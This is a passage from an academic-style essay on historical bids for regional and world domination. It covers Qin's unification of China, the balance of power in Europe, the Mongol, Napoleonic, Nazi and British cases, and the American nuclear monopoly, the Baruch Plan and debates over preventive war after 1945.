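The other states failed to unite for much the same reasons that Kaufman and colleagues list. Each wanted land for itself, and 27 of the 95 wars were attacks by Qin's six rivals on one another. Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting another. For most of this time, Qin was also not the obvious threat. The state of Qi was stronger until 288 BC, and in 284 BC five states, including Qin, joined forces and crushed it. Qin was clearly the most dangerous state only after that, and it had already destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei.

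Qin's rulers also worked to keep their enemies apart. In 312 BC Qin was weaker than Chu and Qi, which were allies. The king of Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to break the alliance. Chu agreed but received only 6 *li*. Its furious king launched two badly planned attacks, lost both and had to give up 600 *li* of his own. In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao 17 years later. Zhao's army held out for two years under a capable commander, so Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have him dismissed, and then won a crushing victory in 260 BC. After its victories Qin killed many enemy soldiers so that the losing states could not rebuild their armies.

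By 257 BC Qin held about half the system's territory, and Hui judges that its six rivals combined could no longer match its strength. Yet ten years later an alliance under a single Wei general beat Qin's army and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after this. In 236 BC Qin began its final campaigns, again using bribes to prevent a last-minute alliance. It conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Qin could more easily turn these states into prefectures because they already had fairly developed bureaucracies.

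Hui points out that Qin's rivals had all adopted parts of its reforms earlier. But by the time Qin was clearly the main threat, every rival except Zhao had suffered a crushing defeat, and a shrinking state finds it harder to pay for further reform.

Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* puts more weight on how Qin avoided looking dangerous. The norms of the time allowed a state to take cities from a major power, but not to annex one entirely. Wei and the state of Qi both broke this rule, and other states formed three coalitions that stopped them. Qin took land piece by piece, so the eight coalitions against it were less determined, and only four of them succeeded. The paper's list of coalitions supports this explanation only weakly. Coalitions succeeded in four of five attempts against a state that had violently annexed a large state, and in three of six against one that had not. Eleven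 cases are too few to tell such a difference from chance. The two explanations are also compatible, since Qin needed both the strength to win its wars and rivals who misjudged it.

### Why nobody unified Europe

Hui (2005) finds that Europe after 1500 and China before the Qin unification both had frequent war, shifting alliances, centralised bureaucracies and growing international trade. In her 2004 article, she suggests asking why Europe's would-be conquerors were so much less effective, instead of treating China as the exception that needs explaining.

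Hui's answer is mainly about how European kings raised armies and money, and she describes the result as a balance of weaknesses more than of strengths. The kings of France and their Habsburg rivals hired mercenaries, borrowed at very high interest rates and sold public offices. This produced large armies quickly but weakened the state over time. The mercenaries' pay was often late, and they mutinied when it was. Lenders demanded control of future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts kept much of the revenue. Even the winners of a war rarely had the money or the administration to absorb what they had conquered, and many wars ended with borders close to where they had started.

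In 1445 Charles VII of France created Europe's first standing army and raised taxes sharply. Hui thinks that if his successors had built on these measures, Europe might have followed a path more like China's. But when they invaded Italy in 1494, they chose easier methods, such as selling offices. These were hard to give up, because a king had to compensate the owners to get the offices back. Prussia and Russia, which carried less of this burden, later strengthened their administrations and helped to partition Poland. Revolutionary France introduced universal conscription and national taxation, and Napoleon then conquered much of the continent before a coalition defeated him.

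European rulers were also less ruthless towards one another. They seldom broke diplomatic rules as openly as Qin did, and Hui finds no case of them slaughtering a defeated European army. She suggests this was partly because they relied on alliances and might later need a defeated enemy as an ally.

Other scholars dispute parts of this account. Qi Haixia cites the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who objects that early Chinese states also used self-defeating methods, and doubts that Europe's methods made its states less powerful. The political scientist Jørgen Møller stresses that Europe, unlike China, had privileged groups strong enough to limit what rulers did. It is hard to say which difference mattered most, because there are only two systems to compare and they differ in many ways.

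Outside powers also helped prevent any one state from dominating Europe. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that powers from beyond the core of the European system, most notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered it and restored the balance. Britain, protected by the sea, persistently opposed whichever state was strongest on the continent. Qi Haixia thinks the state of Qi could have played the same role in China, since it was strong and lay at the edge of the system. But after Qi was nearly destroyed in 284 BC, it mostly stayed neutral, and it joined none of the coalitions formed during Qin's last four decades of expansion.

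### Whom European states allied against

Even in Europe, states did not always ally against the strongest. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested this statistically, treating the strongest land power in Europe and the strongest sea power in the world as separate cases. They report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than this, or against sea powers that were just as dominant at sea.

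*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) finds a sharper contrast over the past five centuries. As power at sea became more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. Alliances with the leading sea power were larger and more frequent than alliances against it. If states balanced against power as such, we would expect the opposite.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to each kind of power's aims. A large army next door can conquer its neighbours, whereas sea powers have usually cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A leading sea power may also be harder to attack, so an alliance against it would achieve less. An actor can apparently become much stronger than everyone else without provoking a coalition, as long as the others don't expect it to conquer them. But the leading sea powers never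 ruled the other great powers, so these results are not evidence that an actor can dominate the world this way. Other states might well have united against a sea power that tried.

Levy and Thompson conclude that the theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems. China counts against even this narrower claim, because its states also shared a continent and faced a growing land power, yet their coalitions failed.

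### From one region to the whole world

The world as a whole differs from all these regions because no power lies outside it that could undo a conquest. Outside powers helped keep Europe divided, and they have often endangered regional hegemons, whose expansion tends to create new enemies. Kaufman and colleagues note that tribes on an empire's border often respond to its pressure by forming states of their own. Assyria dominated the Middle East until the Medes, from the highlands of Iran, helped the Babylonians destroy it.

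In other respects the world should be much harder to conquer than a region. It is far larger, and its peoples have less in common than the subjects of Qin's rivals did. Kaufman and colleagues expect people with a strong local identity to resist foreign rule more fiercely, and they cite the argument that nationalism and the norm of self-determination helped to end Europe's colonial empires. Scholars also disagree about whether conquest is still profitable. The main prizes of war for a Chinese king were farmland and the people who worked it, and he could tax both as soon as he held them. The output of a modern economy may be harder to seize. If conquest adds little to the conqueror's strength, the remaining states have more time to form an alliance.

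A state that has absorbed all its rivals can still fall to revolt. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, 15 years after its final victory, without any foreign conquest. The First Emperor had kept expanding and had imposed such heavy taxes, labour and military service that many people had little to lose by rebelling, and revolts spread across the empire after his death. But China returned only briefly to a system of rival states before the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire, with the help of the bureaucracy that Qin had left behind.

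## What stopped the states that came closest to world power?

The four states that came closest to world power each met a different main obstacle. The Mongol Empire split because its ruling family could not agree on who should rule. Napoleonic France won most of its early land wars but could not reach Britain, which kept helping to form new coalitions. Nazi Germany and its partners fought a coalition that could produce several times as many weapons. The British Empire held the most land of the four, but it never had an army that could coerce the other great powers.

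Each of these states faced more than one limit. Pines, Biran and Rüpke (2021) conclude in *Empires and Their Space* that so many causes affected the size of each empire that no single explanation fits them all. But several limits recur across the four cases, and it matters whether a limit kept a state from conquering its rivals or from holding what it had conquered.

### The Mongol Empire

Of the four, only the Mongols openly claimed the whole world. In 1246 their ruler Güyük Khan answered a letter from Pope Innocent IV by ordering him to come in person, at the head of the princes, and submit. He claimed in his reply, reprinted in Macmillan's *Contrasting Views*, that all lands from sunrise to sunset were already subject to him by God's command. This was false, but the Mongols had reason to be confident. They had united under Chinggis (Genghis) Khan only in 1206, and by 1279 his heirs had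 conquered China, Central Asia, Russia and Iran.

The Mongols had also beaten European armies with little trouble. According to *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242* (Büntgen and Di Cosmo, 2016), an army of probably 130,000 soldiers crossed the Carpathians in the spring of 1241. It defeated the Poles at Leignitz on 9 April and the Hungarians at Mohi two days later. The Mongols then divided the conquered districts among their own headmen and left the crops standing, as if they meant to stay. Early in 1242 they crossed the frozen Danube, spent about two months devastating western Hungary, and left. They raided Hungary and Poland again in later decades but never conquered either.

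The traditional explanation for the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary, which goes back to a papal envoy who visited the Mongol court in 1246, is that the Great Khan Ögedei had died in December 1241 and Batu, the commander in Hungary, had to go home to help choose a successor. But Batu never returned to Mongolia. He stopped on the steppe of southern Russia and built up his own power there. Historians have also proposed that the Mongols had come only to punish a nomadic people who had taken refuge in Hungary, that they had lost too many men attacking stone fortresses, or that the Hungarian plain had too little grass for their horses.

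Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest that the weather helped drive the Mongols out of Hungary. They think a wet spring in 1242 turned much of the plain to marsh, which slowed the cavalry and reduced its pasture. Tree rings from the surrounding mountains indicate four warm summers up to 1241 and then a sharp cooling. In *Climate of doubt* (2017), Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues reply that wet springs normally improve grazing on this drought-prone plain, and that Batu later chose to settle by the marshes of the Volga delta. They give more weight to the Hungarians, who had helped keep the Mongols from crossing the Danube for nine months. Büntgen and Di Cosmo rejected all these criticisms in their *Reply to ‘Climate of doubt’*. The popular story that Ögedei Khan's death saved Europe is therefore unproven.

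The damage from later successions is much clearer. The Mongols had no fixed rule for choosing a great khan, and a candidate needed the backing of the leading princes and commanders. For nearly eight of the ten years after Ögedei's death, they had no great khan. Möngke restored order in 1251 but died on campaign in China in 1259 without naming an heir. His brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke both claimed the title and fought a civil war, which Kublai won in 1264.

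A third brother, Hülegü, had just invaded Syria. He withdrew most of his army, and in 1260 the Mamluk rulers of Egypt defeated the rest at Ain Jalut in Palestine. The succession may not have been his only reason for withdrawing, because he later wrote to the king of France that his men had used up most of the grass and food in Syria.

By 1262 Hülegü was at war with his cousin Berke, who ruled the Mongols in Russia. Ögedei's grandson Kaidu fought Kublai and his successor from 1268 to 1301. By the time Kublai died in 1294, the empire had split into four states, centred on China, Iran, Central Asia and the Volga. Its share of the world's land peaked in 1309, after its parts had fought one another on and off for almost half a century. But division didn't end expansion everywhere. Kublai completed the conquest of southern China in 1279, 15 years after the civil war ended.

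The four states broke down or shrank between the 1330s and the 1390s, and no outside conqueror caused it. Biran and Landa (2024), in *The Chinggisid Crisis of the mid-fourteenth century*, accept that floods, cold, famine and plague put the rulers under great strain. In China the government was spending 20 to 30 percent of its budget on relief. But Biran and Landa consider the main cause political. Mongol rulers relied on nomadic nobles who supplied the army, and those nobles had followed Chinggis Khan's family partly because it promised to conquer the world. Once the rulers gave up that aim, their prestige declined and more factions competed for power, several led by men who had married into the family. If they are right, conquest had helped hold the empire together, so ending it was dangerous.

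### Napoleonic France

By 1810 Napoleon ruled or controlled most of Europe west of Russia. Most European rulers accepted the other great powers as equals, but Pines and colleagues name Napoleon and the sixteenth-century emperor Charles V as exceptions. France fought seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 and again in 1809, Prussia in 1806 and Russia in 1807. But he took only some of their land and left their governments in place, whereas Qin had abolished the states it defeated. Each could therefore join a later coalition, and Britain was usually ready to pay for one.

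Napoleon could not stop this at its source because the British navy controlled the sea. It defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in October 1805. A year after the war ended, Britain had 66 percent of the world's warships (Mandle 2025, *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*). Mandle adds that ships alone could not have won the war, since they cannot take and hold land. Napoleon's disastrous march to Moscow and the Duke of Wellington's advance from Portugal into France also contributed to his defeat.

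Sea power also helped cause those land campaigns. Since Napoleon could not invade Britain, he tried from 1806 to ruin it by closing Europe's ports to British goods. The blockade could work only if the whole coast observed it, so he invaded Portugal in 1807 and took over Spain the next year. A revolt in Spain, supported by British troops, tied down more than 200,000 of his soldiers. Russia began to let trade back in at the end of 1810, and he invaded it in June 1812.

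About 600,000 soldiers took part in that invasion, counting reinforcements, and roughly half were not French. Estimates vary, but perhaps 100,000 came back. Hunger, disease and desertion had destroyed much of the main army before winter began. Napoleon reached Moscow in September, but the Russian government refused to negotiate, and he could not feed his army there until spring.

Napoleon's allies then abandoned him. The commander of the Prussian troops in his army made a truce with the Russians in December 1812, and Prussia declared war on France in March 1813. Austria followed in August and Bavaria in October. That month the coalition's much larger army defeated him at Leipzig, and he abdicated in April 1814. He returned to power in 1815 and lost to a seventh coalition at Waterloo.

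The other powers may not have been bound to unite against France. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that most of them tried to live with French supremacy and several would have accepted it, but that Napoleon would not keep to any settlement. On that view, the main obstacle was his own conduct, and a more restrained ruler could have kept much of what Napoleon had won. But such a ruler might not have tried to dominate the world.

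### Nazi Germany

Historians disagree about whether Hitler wanted to rule the world. Some, often called globalists, think he did. Andreas Hillgruber argued that Hitler planned first to conquer continental Europe and later to fight the United States for supremacy. Norman Goda supports this with evidence that Hitler wanted bases in northwest Africa for use against America. Continentalists think his real aim was a German empire in Europe, above all in the east. A. J. P. Taylor doubted that Hitler had any long-term plan and saw him as an opportunist.

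If the continentalists are right, Germany's war was another failed attempt to dominate a region, and the list of serious bids for world power is even shorter. Either way, Germany never completed the first stage of the plan Hillgruber described. Even a complete victory for the Axis (Germany, Italy and Japan) would have left at least two great powers, Germany and Japan, on opposite sides of the world.

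Even so, by 1942 the Axis had taken territories with a prewar population of nearly 350 million, according to *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998). Including its own people and existing colonies, it controlled about 30 percent of the world's population, close to the shares that Rome and Han China each once held. The table gives Harrison's estimates of the ratio of Allied to Axis resources.

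| Resource | 1938 | 1942 | 1942, without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Territory | 7.5 | 7 | not given |
| Economic output | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The 1938 column compares Britain, France and their colonies with Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies. The 1942 figures add the countries that had since joined either side, mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, and count conquered land under its conqueror. They still use prewar populations and output, so they show what the Axis might have gained if its conquests had kept their value.

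Incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, and the occupiers found it harder to extract resources than they had expected. Meanwhile, American output rose to nearly twice its 1938 level by 1944. Harrison estimates that the Allied great powers produced twice as much as their Axis counterparts in 1941 and 3.3 times as much in 1944. *Economics of WW2*, Harrison's later web page with the book's data, reports a spreadsheet error in the Soviet figures behind these two ratios, so they are approximate.

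The gap in weapons was even wider. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies made about 5 times as many tanks and warships as the Axis, and about 2.5 times as many combat aircraft. By 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million people in their armed forces, two thirds of them on the Allied side.

The result was less certain than these numbers can make it look. Without their colonies, Britain and France had half the population and 70 percent of the output of Germany, Italy and Japan, so they needed Soviet and American help to win. The Soviet Union might well have collapsed. Its income per head was about 40 percent of Germany's, and the economies of poor countries had usually collapsed under massive attack, as Russia's did in the First World War. Harrison thinks the war on the eastern front stayed finely balanced until 1945.

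Harrison attributes the Axis victories up to 1942 to better generalship and fighting power, and says they ended largely because of military failures. He argues that the size of each side's economy decided the war only after that. The gap in economic output is therefore a good explanation for Germany's defeat in a long war, but a weaker one for its failure to win quickly.

### The British Empire

Britain at its height ruled about a quarter of the world's land, but it could not give orders to France, Germany, Russia or the United States. Pines and colleagues think it sought at most to be first among equals with the other great powers. From 1889 its official aim was a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. Even a navy that strong could have faced a larger fleet if all the other powers had united.

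Britain's army was small for a great power, with about 532,000 soldiers in 1914 to Germany's 862,000, by the figures Mandle uses. In Europe Britain therefore depended on allies with larger armies to stop any other power from dominating the continent. The political scientist George Modelski calls this the role of a "power balancer", according to *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey by Joshua Goldstein. Modelski counts Britain as the world's leading power for two successive cycles of about a century each, but by leadership he means keeping order in the global system, which falls far short of ruling the other powers.

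Even Britain's lead at sea depends on how one measures it. One dataset counts major warships and puts Britain's share of the world's naval power in 1865 at 58 percent, while another adds up tonnage and puts it at 28.5 percent. Either way, the lead could not make up for growth in other countries. By 1913 Germany accounted for 14.8 percent of the world's manufacturing and Britain for 13.6 percent, and Germany made twice as much steel as Britain. On a common index of national capabilities, which combines population, industry and military resources, Britain fell from 17.8 percent of the world total in 1900 to 13.8 percent in 1914, while Germany rose from 13.2 to 15.8 percent and the United States from 18.8 to 20.6 percent. The index is a crude guide to military strength, since it predicts who will win a war only slightly better than chance.

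Mandle sees British weakness in the diplomacy of the 1890s too. When the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, Britain accepted arbitration instead of risking a war. Mandle also cites a standoff with France at Fashoda on the Nile, but this example is less convincing because France backed down.

Britain never made a bid for world power, so it is the weakest of the four cases as evidence about such bids. It does show that an actor can lead by a wide margin in territory, trade and ships without being able to command its strongest rivals, and that it can lose that territory quickly. Historians weigh the causes of the empire's end differently, but they include the cost of two world wars, nationalist movements in the colonies, and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union.

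### The limits that recur

Six limits explain most of what went wrong in these cases. For each, the table lists one case that shows it clearly and one that counts against treating it as a general rule.

| Limit | Shown by | Counted against by |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile coalitions | Nazi Germany | Mongol Empire |
| Distance and water | Napoleonic France | British Empire |
| Cost of holding territory | Nazi Germany | British Empire |
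| Subordinates who can defect | Napoleonic France | Nazi Germany |
| Succession | Mongol Empire | British Empire |
| Rivals copying methods | British Empire | Mongol Empire |

Hostile coalitions stopped some of these states, but not all of them. Germany could probably have held Europe against Britain alone, but not against Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together. France had earlier beaten several coalitions in a row, so a coalition doesn't always stop a strong state. The Mongols never faced a lasting coalition of their enemies, and their empire broke up anyway. The record of states allying against the strongest power is also mixed in other regions.

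**Distance and water.** The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the main obstacle to world domination is the difficulty of moving military force across oceans against another great power. Conquering such a power requires landing an army, but ships can land only part of it at a time, and the defender can attack that part on the beach before the rest arrives. Mearsheimer calls this "the stopping power of water" and uses it to explain why Britain never tried to conquer Europe, and why the United States took no territory in Europe or Northeast Asia in the twentieth century. It would also explain why neither Napoleon nor Hitler invaded Britain, and it fits the Mongols' failed invasions of Japan in 1274 and 1281, although storms did much of the damage there.

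Water did not stop Britain from conquering India, thousands of miles away. Mearsheimer can answer that India was not a great power with a modern army. The Normandy landings of 1944 are harder for him to explain because they succeeded against a great power, though the Allies had Britain as a base just across the Channel and most of the German army was fighting in the east. A more basic objection is that Britain and the United States may have held back because they did not want to conquer other great powers, in which case their restraint is weak evidence that water prevents such conquests. Mearsheimer's argument also doesn't explain why the Mongol Empire divided, since an army could cross nearly all of it on horseback.

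**The burden of holding territory.** Germany's conquests produced less than its leaders had expected, and Napoleon used up soldiers in Spain that he needed elsewhere. But some conquests pay for themselves. Indian taxes funded most of the army that held India for Britain and fought for Britain abroad. The political scientist Peter Liberman argues that even Nazi Germany made a large profit from occupied western Europe, because a ruthless occupier can extract much of a modern economy's output with few troops. Harrison's evidence that output fell under occupation is compatible with this, because an occupier can still gain by taking a large share of a shrinking economy.

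**Subordinates can defect.** A ruler needs generals, governors and allies, and anyone strong enough to be useful may also be strong enough to leave. One of Napoleon's former marshals, Bernadotte, became heir to the Swedish throne and led an army against him in 1813. The next year, several of the marshals still serving Napoleon pressed him to abdicate. Hitler kept far more control. Italy changed sides in 1943 and a group of German officers tried to kill him in July 1944, but most of the army and civil service obeyed him until the last weeks of the war, even though Germany was losing badly.

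The Mongol wars after 1259 are the clearest example of succession limiting a state's power. Napoleon and Hitler both lost power before anyone could inherit it, so they don't test this limit. In Britain, the crown passed without a war over the succession throughout the nineteenth century, while elected governments did most of the ruling. Succession is therefore mainly a danger where power depends on one person and no accepted rule decides who comes next.

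**Rivals copied the leading states' methods.** Britain industrialised first, but European and American competitors broke its industrial monopoly in the second half of the nineteenth century. After Napoleon defeated them, Prussia and Austria adopted parts of the French military system, including larger citizen forces, and used them against him in 1813. The Mongols' advantage was harder to copy because it depended on huge herds of horses and on men who had ridden and used bows since childhood. Most farming states never matched it, and the empire had divided long before they could.

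### Failing to conquer and failing to hold

Napoleon and Hitler fell to coalitions of rivals they had never defeated or had defeated only temporarily, and their empires lasted only a few years at full size. The other main limits on their conquests were water and the size of the territory they tried to cross in Russia. The Mongols and the British held very large empires for about a century and lost them with little or no conquest from outside. The Mongols' main problems were succession and powerful subordinates, while Britain's were the cost of empire, the loss of its economic lead and the resistance of the people it ruled.

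The Mongols failed both to keep expanding and to hold together what they had conquered. They could not take or keep Hungary, Syria or Japan even before their states broke down. Each failure contributed to the other, because disputes inside the ruling family drew armies away from the frontier, and the family found it harder to keep its followers loyal once expansion had ended.

Britain faced rebels with foreign help when France, Spain and the Netherlands joined the war over its American colonies. A state that had conquered the whole world would not have that problem, but it would still have to pay for garrisons, keep its governors and generals loyal, and pass on power without a civil war. None of these four states got far enough to show whether that is possible across the whole world.

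## Why did American leads in 1945 and 1991 not become world rule?

The United States has twice been far stronger than any other country, after the Second World War and again after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. It did not try to conquer the world either time. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it probably had too few to defeat the Soviet Union, and President Truman did not want to use them again. After 1991 it led in almost every kind of power, but Russia and China could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. Napoleon and Hitler tried for supremacy and lost, whereas the American cases leave open whether an attempt could have succeeded.

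### How large the lead was after 1945

By 1945, the war had wrecked most of the world's other industrial economies, while the American economy had grown. The United States may have produced about half of the world's manufactured goods that year, but the common claim that it produced half of all output is probably too high. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1950, when Europe and Japan had partly recovered, the United States produced about 27 percent of world output and the Soviet Union just under 10 percent.

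The atomic arsenal was small. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
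| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

American planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 atomic bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). When Truman learned in 1947 how few the United States had, someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The stockpile did not reach 400 until 1951, two years after the first Soviet test.

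The United States also had limited means of delivering its bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that only 22 B-29 bombers could carry them in 1947. The B-29 lacked the range for some Soviet targets, and Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. Crews often had outdated or wrong information about where their targets were. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs and told few officers how many there were. A 1947 war plan called Broiler would have dropped 34 bombs on 24 cities. Its planners assumed a stock of at least 100, about twice what the commission had in June 1948.

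These limits eased quickly. Weapons and Warfare counts more than 120 aircraft able to deliver atomic bombs by January 1949, and six teams to assemble the bombs. In an April 1950 briefing, Strategic Air Command (1950), the Air Force's nuclear bombing force, reported having 512 bombers, half of them equipped for atomic bombs.

Even a successful attack might not have won the war. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, 1949), the first systematic American study of the question, estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people. Harmon's committee expected that the bombing would not make the country surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control, and that it would make most of the population more willing to fight.

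American planners took this result seriously. Historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in December 1949. The planners assumed that the Soviet army would overrun most of Western Europe despite the bombing. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war.

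On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. The test ended the American monopoly after four years. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb in November and a third at the end of December.

### What the monopoly achieved in diplomacy

The atomic bomb gave American negotiators little leverage. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart to stop stalling, or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Holloway finds that the bomb made Stalin more stubborn, not more willing to compromise as the Americans had hoped, because he feared that any concession would invite more pressure. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a signal, but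 they were ordinary bombers that could not carry atomic weapons.

Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so these episodes show only how Stalin responded to an implied one. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious but also made agreement harder.

The main official proposal was to give up the nuclear monopoly on American terms. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this proposal developed. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal suggested a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

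The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process early without losing much. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators.

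At the end of 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. Stalin was working on his own bomb, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) suggests he would not accept limits that might have locked in the American monopoly. American officials thought Soviet troops threatened Europe. They would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls, according to an official history published by OSTI. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

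If the Baruch Plan had worked, it would have created something like Bostrom's singleton without conquest, though only for atomic energy. The United States offered to give up its nuclear lead in exchange for security, but it would not risk disarming before international controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not risk accepting those controls before the United States disarmed.

### The arguments for preventive war

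Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic arsenal. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly argued for starting a war to secure peace, but the government disowned the speech.

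The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known supporter of a milder version. He wanted a world government with control of atomic weapons, and thought the West could force the Soviet Union to join only while the Soviets had no bomb. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that Russell's critics confused a conditional threat with a call for immediate attack. However, someone who makes such a threat expecting it to fail is in effect choosing war.

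Perkins finds that Russell never called for an unconditional attack. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia and a "world empire" could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly favoured threatening war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and thought the Soviets would probably give way. He became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) repeated his support for the threat, but Perkins notes that he no longer expected there that the Russians would yield without war.

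David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* describes Russell's policy as a strategy for preventing a later and much worse war. Albert Einstein shared Russell's aim but rejected the threat. He would have invited the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, started one without it. Russell's plan was more dangerous because, as he said in 1959, such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out. The plan also depended on the West winning quickly, and Russell was badly mistaken about that if Harmon's committee was right.

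No government adopted either version. In April 1950, NSC 68, an American policy paper, considered a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and rejected it. NSC 68 estimated that atomic bombing alone would not force a surrender and that the Soviet army could still seize most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

Truman himself was strongly reluctant to use the bomb. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade, at which the military asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused. He told the generals and officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But in September he told military leaders that, although he prayed he would never have to order its use, he would do so if necessary.

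### Was the lead too small, or did the United States choose not to use it?

The United States may never have been strong enough during these four years to conquer the Soviet Union, in which case it did not pass up a chance at world rule. Alternatively, it may have held a decisive strategic advantage and chosen not to use it.

The shortage of bombs and aircraft supports the first reading, but the shortage was partly a choice. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The services asked for $29 billion in the 1950 budget, and Truman held them to about half. A government that wanted to rule the world would presumably have kept a much larger army and built bombs faster. The United States could also have attacked without fear of atomic retaliation, a position no country has had since against a major rival.

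The United States might have kept its nuclear monopoly without occupying the Soviet Union, since it only had to stop other countries from building a bomb. But it had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and its bombers could not reliably destroy plants it could not locate. It also saw little reason to hurry, because it expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

Truman was under pressure to demobilise. American soldiers overseas demonstrated in January 1946 because they were not going home fast enough. It is hard to imagine them agreeing to invade the Soviet Union and then police the rest of the world. A president who wanted world rule would have had to overcome this resistance as well as the Soviet army, which, according to Battle, had 175 divisions in 1948. Many of those divisions were well below full strength, but so were the Western forces facing them.

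The first reading therefore seems more likely for the forces the United States actually had. It is much less certain whether a fully mobilised United States could have won. It would have had an economy several times the size of the Soviet Union's, a growing stock of bombs and no enemy able to bomb its cities. But it would have had to occupy a country that had recently defeated the German army, while keeping the support of its allies and its own population. Even victory would only have removed its strongest rival, and it would still have had to control everyone else to rule the world.

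The United States may have had its best chance at world rule after its nuclear monopoly ended. Its stockpile grew to 1,169 weapons in 1953 and 2,422 in 1955, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 200 and few ways to deliver them to America. By then, however, a war would have done enormous harm to American allies. Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower in 1954 that four or five hydrogen bombs could kill several million people in London.

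### What the United States could compel after 1991

Political scientists call the international system unipolar if one state is far more powerful than any other. After the Soviet collapse, most of them described the system as unipolar, with the United States as the leading state. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, define unipolarity by resources such as military forces, economic output and technology. They argue that in the 1990s the United States had a larger lead in all three at once than any country since the mid-seventeenth century. Most of the world's richest countries were also its allies.

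In *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth complain that sceptics had raised the standard for unipolarity. The term originally meant that there was only one great power, which is a much lower bar than global dominance. By the late 1990s, many people were treating every problem that the United States couldn't solve alone as a sign that unipolarity was over.

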